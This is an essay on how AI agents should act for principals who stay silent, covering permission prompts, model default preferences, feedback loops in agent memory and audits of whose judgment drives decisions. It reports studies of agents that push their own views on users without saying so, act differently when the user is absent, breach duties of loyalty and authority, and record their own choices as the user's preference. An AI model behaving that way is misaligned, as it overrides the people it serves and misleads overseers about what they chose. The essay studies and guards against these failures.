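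In the 2016 model, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised the results to any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the earlier assumptions were typically unrealistic. The Medicare evidence described earlier supports that criticism, because members were only slightly more likely to act when their plan fitted them badly.

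### Keeping the default until the case is strong

The calculations above also assume that the agent's estimates are unbiased. An agent whose company earns a commission on every switch may overestimate the gain from switching. Economists have long studied how much freedom to give someone who knows more than the person they act for but has a known bias.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a firm entering a new market. The local manager knows how much the firm should invest but always prefers to invest somewhat more. Headquarters doesn't know which market conditions are likely, so it looks for the rule that limits its loss in the worst case.

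In their model, the right investment is a number between 0 and 1, the manager wants to exceed it by *b*, and the loss is the square of the distance between the right investment and the actual one. If *b* is 0.5, letting the manager choose freely has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Ignoring him and always investing 0.5 is no better, and neither is any other fixed rule. The best rule reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.17. It has three parts:

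1. The manager can always choose a default, here an investment of about 0.41.
2. He can never choose anything in a gap just above the default, here up to about 0.59.
3. Beyond the gap, he can sometimes choose freely within a lower and an upper limit, which headquarters draws at random.

The manager picks the permitted investment closest to the one he wants, so he leaves the default only when he wants to invest more than the midpoint between the default and the lower limit. If that limit were 0.7, he would stay with the default unless he wanted to invest more than about 0.55. The gap rules out small increases, which his bias would otherwise lead him to make even when conditions were poor.

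A householder could impose a similar hurdle. If commissions might inflate the agent's estimate of the gain by as much as £60, she could let it switch tariffs only when the estimate is above £60. The agent could then act on the £100 estimate based on her own household, but not on the £42.50 estimate it would make from the national survey alone.

This uses the idea of a hurdle, but the proof doesn't apply because a tariff choice is yes or no, while the manager chooses an amount. The improvement in the model also comes from setting the limits at random, and few householders would want their agent's limits set that way. He and colleagues do show that headquarters doesn't need to know the exact size of the bias, only its direction and maximum.

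A more practical difference is who chose the default. Headquarters sets its own default to protect itself, but the householder's energy supplier set hers. A hurdle that keeps her on the supplier's tariff protects her from the agent's bias but leaves her exposed to the supplier's. The hurdle should be no higher than the agent's plausible bias requires, and it should be lower when the default is clearly bad, as it was for Medicare members whose plans didn't cover their drugs.

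### How people approve agents' actions

In all these formulas, *a* is the chance that the principal actually considers the question, which can be much lower than the chance that she presses a button. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides evidence on this difference because it used to ask users by default before running commands on their computers.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To find out how closely people read the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5%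 after 50 or more requests.

In the tariff example, these rates would determine whether the agent should ask. If the householder has a 17% chance of considering the message, asking before switching prevents £3.40 of expected loss, slightly more than the £3 it costs. At 5%, asking prevents only £1 of expected loss, so it isn't worthwhile. The rates come from programmers reading commands, so they are only an illustration, but they show how an agent's earlier questions can make its next one not worth asking. Before asking a trivial question, the agent should therefore take into account that the principal will pay less attention to a serious one later.

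The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents can run for longer without interruption. But users' behaviour outside the experiment also suggests that they tire of the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people gave it more freedom as they gained experience.

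People consider some questions more carefully than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may give people more to disagree with than single commands do, but they also come before the work starts and describe what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easier to judge than one step out of a hundred. An agent handling a household's bills would probably learn more from one question about the whole contract than from separate requests for permission to compare prices, fill in a form and submit it.

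In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automated check by default on most of its paid plans. A separate classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. This is a better safeguard than a person who doesn't read the requests. A classifier can identify deleting a database as dangerous, but it can't determine unstated preferences, such as whether a householder minds doing her washing at night.

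#### Should the agent ask whenever it has no instruction?

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view. It proposes letting users sort actions into tiers by how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are and whether they can be reversed, and then decide in which tiers the agent may act alone. In the paper's travel-booking prototype, the agent must ask before any type of action for which the user has set no preference. If the user is absent, it must either flag the decision for her or decline to act. By this standard, the paper finds Claude Code's new default too permissive.

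The tiers are a good idea, but someone who never opens the settings won't have set any. The agent would have to ask her about everything, and by the fiftieth question she would probably be approving requests without reading them. Companies could avoid this by supplying sensible default tiers that she can change, so that the agent asks only about serious actions. They would also have to tell her what those tiers are. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products and found that only 40% of the settings and actions had documented default behavior.

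### Finding the choices worth a question

An agent that rarely asks questions has to recognise when one matters. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with blind and low-vision people, who may not know that an agent has made a choice for them because they cannot see the options it passed over. Four participants used a web agent for a week and gave it 638 requests. Of the tasks it could carry out, 19% lacked necessary details, and in 13% the agent chose arbitrarily among options that fitted the request equally well. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent chose among several at the same price without mentioning that their flavours and ratings differed.

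The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. At each step, it generates questions about what the user might want and tries to answer them from the request, the current page and what it has done so far. If it can't answer one that matters, it stops and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. In a study with ten blind and low-vision users, Morae completed more tasks than OpenAI's Operator and another agent that never paused, and the participants' choices matched their preferences better.

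Morae's method suits someone who is silent because she doesn't know there is anything to decide. It also leads to fewer questions, since the agent first tries to answer them itself. But the ten people in the study had just made a request and were waiting for the result, so they were likely to respond. A householder whose agent pauses overnight to ask about an expiring contract may not see the question until the contract has renewed. The study was also too small and short to show whether users would still read the agent's questions after several months.

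People differ in how often they want to be asked. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could adapt to simulated users who hinted at such preferences through their behaviour, for example by giving a whole task in one short message. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on user experience and 18.5% higher on following the preferences. The improvement in user experience ranged from 3.6% for Kimi K2 to 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Language models both played the users and judged the results, so the figures are weak evidence of how much people would notice. Someone who says nothing also gives an agent very few hints, and short replies could mean that she trusts it or that she is busy.

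Timing also affects the calculation. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, propose that agents should distinguish moments when help is welcome from moments when they should hold back, and should let people defer, reject or change what the agent suggests. They have not tested the proposal, but it fits the formula well, because a question at a convenient moment is more likely to get an answer and less of a nuisance. An agent could raise the tariff while the householder is already looking at her bill. If she pressed a "remind me on Sunday" button, the agent would also learn that she had seen the question and hadn't made up her mind.

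### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, says Claude should attend to more than the literal request, including the user's final goals and "background desiderata", the standards a user expects Claude to meet but wouldn't think to mention. For instance, a programmer who asks for a bug fix probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language.

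They also limit this kind of inference. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when there is genuine ambiguity. But it should not check in more than necessary on simple tasks. It should also respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life.

OpenAI's guidance is similar but puts more emphasis on an action's consequences. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, since updated, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill gaps in their instructions themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

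OpenAI's test of sensitivity is useful for the tariff. Telling the householder that her contract is about to end is a good idea whether or not she minds night-time washing, so the agent can do it without knowing her preference. Whether to sign the new contract depends on that preference, so the agent needs her answer or better evidence. Anthropic's emphasis on autonomy adds a reason to ask even when the agent is fairly confident, because how she runs her home is her decision.

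Both companies wrote this guidance mainly for a user who has asked for something. Background desiderata help an agent carry out a task well, but they don't establish that the user wanted it done. The instruction to ask when in doubt also doesn't cover what the agent should do if nobody replies, which is the most likely outcome with a silent principal. The guidance describes what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

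### A procedure for silent principals

An agent could combine these rules in the following order. It should already have authority over the type of decision involved, and the principal should have agreed beforehand to any arrangement that lets the agent act without a reply.

1. **Find the deadline and the default.** Work out what will happen if nobody acts, when it will happen, and whether the principal could undo it. Sometimes the default is the irreversible outcome, as when home insurance is about to lapse.

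2. **Check whether the action is reversible.** If she could undo it cheaply, and the agent expects it to benefit her, silence can count as permission. If it could cause serious harm that she couldn't undo, silence counts as refusal. If every option is hard to reverse, including doing nothing, choose the one that limits the worst loss and keep trying to reach her or someone with authority to decide.

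3. **Apply the spending limit.** The limit should cover the most she could lose as well as the price, and it should apply to the year's total as well as to each decision. Otherwise an agent with a £50 limit could make fifty £40 mistakes. Under a £50 limit, the agent could not sign the new tariff without an answer while it might still cost her £100 more than the old one. Her bank or the payment system should enforce the limit, so that the agent can't reason its way around it.

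4. **Ask if the question is worth the interruption.** Multiply the chance that she will consider it by the expected loss from the best alternative to asking, and ask if the result is greater than the cost. Put the whole decision in one message, early enough for her to think about it, and tell her what will happen if she doesn't reply.

5. **If she doesn't answer, wait if waiting will help.** The agent should expect to learn something worth more than the delay costs. For the tariff, it could collect a month of meter readings, provided that the offer stays open and she can still leave the old contract.

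6. **Act only if the case passes the hurdle.** The expected gain should exceed any plausible bias in the agent's estimate, and the action must still be within the limits in steps 2 and 3. If it isn't, leave the default in place and set a date to look again.

7. **Give notice afterwards.** Tell her what changed, why, what it could cost her and how to reverse it, and send the message while she still has time to do so. If a new energy contract has a two-week cancellation period, a summary at the end of the month would arrive too late.

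## How an agent's own judgment replaces the person's, and how to test for it

An agent can follow every step of that procedure and still replace the person's judgment with its own. The procedure starts from a guess about what she wants, and if she has said nothing, much of that guess may come from the language model the agent runs on.

An agent's judgment can replace the person's even if the company behind the agent earns no commission. When evidence of what the person wants is missing, the agent may make the choice it usually makes. If it is told to act in the person's best interests, it may apply its own view of what is good for people. It may also find its own earlier choices in its memory and treat them as the person's.

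### What models choose when they know nothing about the person

A model default is the choice a language model makes when told nothing about the person it acts for. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured these defaults in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should judge what would suit a typical person.

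Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. A product's position on the page also affected how often the agents chose it. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

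When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model began buying different products, and its bias moved from the bottom row to the top. A shopper who relied on it would have received different goods after the update, although nothing about her had changed. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to layout, but they still have to choose when the shopper gives no guidance.

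#### Attitudes to risk

Defaults also affect how much risk an agent takes with someone's money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely the returns vary, both in per cent. The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at

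*μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *β* shows how heavily risk counts against it. A model with a *β* of zero would simply take the highest expected return.

All 12 models were risk averse, but *β* ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. To see what that means, take a cautious portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. The formula gives these values:

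| Model | *β* | Value of the cautious portfolio | Value of the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 3.6 | −1.4 |

If a saver left this choice to her agent, Alibaba's Qwen would probably pick the riskier portfolio and Mistral's Ministral the cautious one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also tend to favor opposite portfolios, though both come from OpenAI.

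The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences were rarely circular. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the labels. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects matter most when the options are close in value. If a householder's records make the two tariffs look about equally good for her, her contract could depend on which one the agent's software lists first.

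The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the models would show the same preferences after deliberating longer. They did show that training can change these preferences. They trained a small Llama model towards *β* values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and on portfolios it had not seen, it chose as if *β* were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

This would help a saver who knows how much risk she wants to take. But a company that trained its agent this way would have to choose an attitude to risk for every customer who never stated one, though it could at least tell them what it had chosen.

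Defaults may not weaken as models become more capable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models, found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. It measured which tasks the models preferred to perform, such as shorter ones when the work was dull, so it is only indirect evidence about the choices they make for a user.

### Failing to notice that the evidence settles nothing

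An agent that recognised a gap in its evidence could ask or wait instead of using a default. To test whether models recognise such gaps, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions about them. Some questions could be answered from the lists. For example, someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must prefer *a* to *c*. Other questions had no answer, because an item was missing from the list or nothing in the list connected the two items.

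The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much worse on the questions without an answer, and in several settings they got almost none of them right. A model scored a point on these questions only if it replied that nobody could tell from the list. But the gap was nearly as large when the researchers also gave credit to models that answered and stated the assumption they had made.

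Some questions asked models to compare bundles of items. Suppose a householder has ranked four things she wants from a tariff, in order: a low bill, quiet nights, one price all day and the freedom to leave. The time-of-use tariff offers only the low bill, and the flat tariff offers the other three. Her ranking does not show whether a low bill matters more to her than the other three combined.

On questions of this form, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when the other bundle held 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. An agent that did this would switch the householder's tariff and could cite her own ranking as the reason.

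Offering "not enough information" as one of several possible answers helped on some questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose it too often, including when the list determined the answer. Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably help. When the models could write code, they built their assumptions into the program and got every undetermined bundle comparison wrong.

These were formal puzzles, and newer models may do better. In everyday life, a sensible guess is also often more useful than being told that the question has no answer. But an agent may treat its guess as a conclusion drawn from the evidence. It would then overestimate the chance that it is right, so it would ask too few questions.

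### When the instruction is to do what is best for her

Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as the people she represents would vote, from a trustee, who votes for what she judges to be good for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models take both roles.

GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on policy proposals for each of these people. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much she would benefit from a yes vote and from a no vote, in the short term and in the long term. In one version of the experiment, the trustee's vote went to whichever option had the higher value of

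*w* × short-term benefit + (1 − *w*) × long-term benefit,

so a small *w* gave most weight to the long term. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without a biography, and used this as its default.

On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, all four models gave their default answers more often when they acted as trustees and put most weight on the long term.

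| Model | Votes matching its default as a delegate | Votes matching its default as a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, averaged over the four models, rose from 59% to 92%. The effect was largest for the imaginary Republicans, whose votes matched the model default 19% of the time when the models predicted how they would vote and almost 62% when the models judged what would be good for them. The figure fell slightly among Democrats, from 92% to 86%, and rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000.

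On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the change of role moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on all of these questions, so a pull towards the default would have moved the votes the same way, whether or not the models had reasoned well about anyone's interests.

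Part of the shift on contested issues could reflect a correct judgment of the voters' interests. A voter on a low income, for example, might really gain from universal healthcare. Nobody can check this, or the delegates' predictions, because the voters do not exist. Fulay and colleagues also covered only American issues and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

When choosing the tariff, a delegate would try to predict which contract the householder would sign. A trustee would have to decide how much £100 a year is worth compared with a quiet evening, and without evidence from her, the agent has to rely on its own judgment. The philosophical dispute about paternalism is partly about whether anyone should make that decision for another adult. Even people who accept it in principle would want to know whose values the agent was using.

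#### A newer test of advice

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on 220 questions with no correct answer, on topics from student debt to software design. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in separate conversations, a user who leaned towards one side or the other asked about the same question.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores favouring the side the first model had picked. The average of the two replies' scores measures the model's own influence, and half the difference between them measures the user's. If a reply scores +3 when the user shares the model's position and −1 when she doesn't, the model's influence is 1 and the user's is 2.

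All six models could argue either side almost equally well when asked, so differences in their advice did not come from a lack of ability. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open-weight models mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed users towards the side it had picked. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but when the researchers had forced them to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%.

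When users described the question as a hypothetical case and leaned against the model's view, 46% of replies criticised their position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when they leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

Every user in this experiment had stated a leaning that the models could follow, but a silent principal gives no such guidance. An agent that has to sign one contract or another must also choose, so a model that seems neutral in conversation may still have a strong default when it acts.

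### How the agent's choice becomes her preference

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes personal agents as working in a closed loop. The agent infers what a user prefers, acts on it, observes the result and updates its inference, coming closer to what she wants each time. But if she contributes nothing to the loop, the agent can become more and more certain of a preference it made up.

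Suppose the agent starts out thinking the householder is equally likely to hate washing at night or not to mind it. If she doesn't mind, switching would gain her £100 a year. If she hates it, switching would leave her £20 worse off. On average, then, switching gains her £40. She has a 50% chance of answering a message, the attention each message takes is worth £3 to her, and she has agreed that the agent may act if she doesn't reply.

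After each renewal, the agent records the contract as her choice. It then updates its estimate with the formula for noisily rational choice described earlier. Under that formula, the first kind of householder picks the time-of-use tariff 88% of the time, and the second kind picks it 40% of the time.

| Renewal | Estimated chance that she doesn't mind | Expected loss a question would prevent | What the agent does | What it records |
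|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | £5.00 | Asks, gets no reply and switches | "Chose time-of-use" |
| Second | 69% | £3.13 | Asks, gets no reply and renews | "Chose time-of-use again" |
| Third | 83% | £1.72 | Renews without asking | "Prefers time-of-use" |

After the third renewal, the agent's estimate reaches 91%, even though the householder has never expressed a view. The agent has now stopped asking for one because a question no longer seems worth £3. Its estimate should still be close to 50%, because it would have made the same three choices for either kind of householder.

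The new tariff can also distort other evidence of her preferences. If the agent runs the washing machine at midnight because electricity is cheaper then, the smart meter will record midnight washing. Someone reading the data a year later might conclude that she likes to do her laundry at night. If she switches to another company's agent and takes her stored preferences with her, the new agent will treat the old agent's default as a fact about her.

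Engineers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, already know this problem. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) traces how recommendations affect which items people rate, how the ratings affect the system's estimate of their tastes, and how that estimate determines the next recommendations. The paper derives a correction for the system's influence. Corrected ratings can still provide information about people's tastes because they depend partly on what people like, but three contracts that the agent chose by itself contain no such information.

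A record in memory can influence decisions on unrelated matters. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral memories, the models almost never named one option without explaining the trade-off. When the memory included a preference for short answers, they did this in 3% to 38% of their replies, depending on the model, and so made the decision for a user who had asked only for brevity.

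The tariff problem is easy to fix. The agent should record who made each choice and what the principal had seen at the time, for example "Agent switched the tariff; no reply to one message". It should then leave out its own choices when it estimates what she prefers.

### Why approval is weak evidence

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows how people can be happy with an agent that represents them unevenly. A company therefore can't defend its agents just by saying that its customers are happy with them. Fell recruited 12 people in Britain to help build agents that would speak for them on household energy. One of them told him, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs", and said she would be happy to let AI find the best one.

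Each participant filled in a survey about her values, personality and home. GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of her, which she corrected during an interview of about an hour. She and her agent then answered some energy questions, and she compared their answers. If they differed too much, the description was revised and the agent tried again. Later, she and the agent separately answered a new set of questions.

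Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, some agents always took the same side as the person they represented, while others took a different side on nearly every question. The agents did best on questions where the participants agreed with one another, which is where knowing about the individual matters least.

The errors also followed a pattern. The agents never answered "neither", as people sometimes did, and they expressed strong support or opposition more often. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever a person and her agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. People who objected worried about needing the car urgently, whereas the agents cited the benefits to the grid.

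None of the participants could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only her own agent. They had also seen mostly good matches, since they could fix the bad ones during the interview. Fell suggests that people tend to read general statements as personal and to like things they helped to make. Some participants adopted the agent's answer because they thought it was better than their own. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine", because taking part gave people confidence in the agent without showing them where it went wrong.

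Twelve people and one model are too few to show how common this is. Many of the questions were also unfamiliar, and people might have answered them differently on another day, so a mismatch is not always the agent's mistake. But that inconsistency can't easily explain why the agents were so much more alike than the people they represented.

Other experiments also suggest that people are poor judges of their agents. Participants in *Should I State or Should I Show?* picked the better-matched agent only slightly more often than chance. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that in Anthropic's marketplace for its employees, people whose agents ran on the stronger model closed about two more deals on average than those with the weaker model, who thought their deals were just as fair.

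A rough calculation shows how little an approval may be worth. Suppose that 20% of an agent's proposals are wrong for its principal. She approves 97% of the good ones and 86% of the bad ones, which is close to how users of Claude Code and the testers in the dangerous-command experiment behaved. After she approves a proposal, the chance that it is wrong for her is

(0.20 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 × 0.86 + 0.80 × 0.97) = 18%.

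Her approval has reduced the chance that the proposal is wrong by only two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. The agent would learn far more from a refusal, which would raise that chance to 54%.

### Measuring how well an agent represents someone

If satisfaction is a poor measure, evaluators have to look at what the agent achieved and how. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, uses two measures to do this for agents that arrange meetings or negotiate purchases.

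**Outcome optimality** is the share of the available benefit that the agent wins for its principal. In a purchase, it is

(buyer's limit − price paid) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

If the buyer would pay up to £100 and the seller would accept £60, a deal at £95 scores 5 ÷ 40, or 0.125.

**Due diligence** is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple program written to act like a reasonable representative. The program gathers information before acting, opens with an offer that favours the principal, and concedes only when it has no better options left. This second measure distinguishes skill from luck, because an agent that accepts the first offer without reading it will sometimes get a good deal.

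The four models tested nearly always booked the meeting or closed the sale, but most of their purchases scored close to zero on outcome optimality. GPT-4.1 did badly on both diligence and outcome in 95% of its purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently but still got a poor deal in roughly 90% of theirs. They did better at scheduling meetings, where Gemini 3 Flash did well on both measures in 90% of tasks. Explicitly telling the agents to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, but hardly helped GPT-4.1.

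The other side in every negotiation was Gemini 3 Flash, so the scores might differ against another opponent. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using fixed rules to determine how the other side bargains. Its benchmark checks for breaches of five duties taken from agency law, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within the agent's authority. Across all the models tested, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, and the rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. A completed deal is therefore poor evidence that the agent served its principal properly.

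Agents may also perform differently when the user is absent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared eight models negotiating with and without the user present. On average, the models won more for users who were present. The difference appeared mostly in games about prices, and Claude Sonnet 5's average difference was small. Anyone testing an agent that will act for people who stay silent should therefore test it without a user who answers.

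Neither benchmark tests whether an agent has correctly inferred what its principal wants. In the calendar tasks, Microsoft gives the agent a score for how much the user would like each time slot. If the agent instead inferred those scores from an old calendar and got them wrong, it could bargain perfectly for a meeting at a time the user hates.

### Four tests of who is deciding

An auditor can find out where an agent's choices come from by changing one thing at a time.

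1. **Change the model and keep the person.** Give two models the same records about the same householder and see whether they choose the same tariff. If they don't, at least one of the choices depends on something other than the evidence about her. The mock shop was a test of this kind, with an anonymous shopper.

2. **Change the evidence about the person and keep the model.** Replace the records of a householder who runs her appliances at midnight with those of someone who complained about a noisy machine. If the agent gives the same answer, it is probably not using the records. The new evidence has to be relevant, because an agent that changes its choice when only the customer's name changes has a different problem.

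3. **Reverse the default.** Tell the agent in one run that the flat tariff will renew if nobody acts, and in another that the time-of-use tariff will. If it leaves the default in place both times, whoever set the default is making the decision. That may be reasonable when the evidence is thin, but the agent should not report the result as her preference. The auditor should also swap the order of the options, given how much position affected the models in the portfolio and shopping experiments.

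4. **Compare the agent with informed principals.** Pay a sample of customers to study both tariffs, perhaps try them, and make a choice that the agent never sees. Then count how often the agent chooses the same for each person. As with the patients' relatives, the score to beat is that of giving everyone the most popular answer. Asking some people again a month later shows how stable their own choices are.

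The fourth test is the most expensive, but the others can't replace it, because only people's own informed choices can show whether an agent responds to evidence correctly. Two models may agree because they share a default, as all 12 models in the portfolio study shared an aversion to risk. An agent may also respond to evidence wrongly, for example by assuming that anyone over 70 hates new tariffs.

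#### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor picks 100 household decisions, each with two options, on which sensible people disagree. She runs the agent on all of them, then repeats the runs, changing one thing at a time. All the figures in this example are invented.

| What she changes | Decisions that come out differently |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The model | 30 |
| The evidence about the person | 10 |

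The first row is a check on randomness, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Its four changes are too few to account for the other results. The difference between 30 and 10 is also too large to attribute to chance, since its margin of error with 100 decisions is at most about 12 percentage points. Replacing the model changed three times as many decisions as replacing the person did, so the model influenced these decisions more than the person did.

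How bad this is depends on how many decisions *should* have changed with the person. Suppose the auditor swapped the records of people from the sample in the fourth test, and their informed choices differed in 40 of the 100 decisions. A perfect agent would have changed its choice in those 40. This agent changed its choice in only ten, so even if all ten changes were right, it missed three-quarters of the differences. If the informed choices had differed in only 12 decisions, ten changes would be about the right number, and the main concern would be the 30 decisions that depend on the model.

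The comparison also depends on which models and which people the auditor picks. Two versions of the same model may differ very little, and two householders with similar habits may want the same things. She should choose people whose informed choices are known to vary and use several models from different developers. She should also report the results separately for each type of decision, because an agent might follow the evidence closely when it buys groceries and ignore it when it chooses insurance.

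A household agent could run a small version of the first test before it acts. It could send the same evidence to a model from another developer, without revealing its own choice, and treat any disagreement as a sign that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If one model would switch the householder's tariff and the other would renew it, the agent should ask her. If both would switch, it still has to check whether they would also switch for a householder who hates washing at night.
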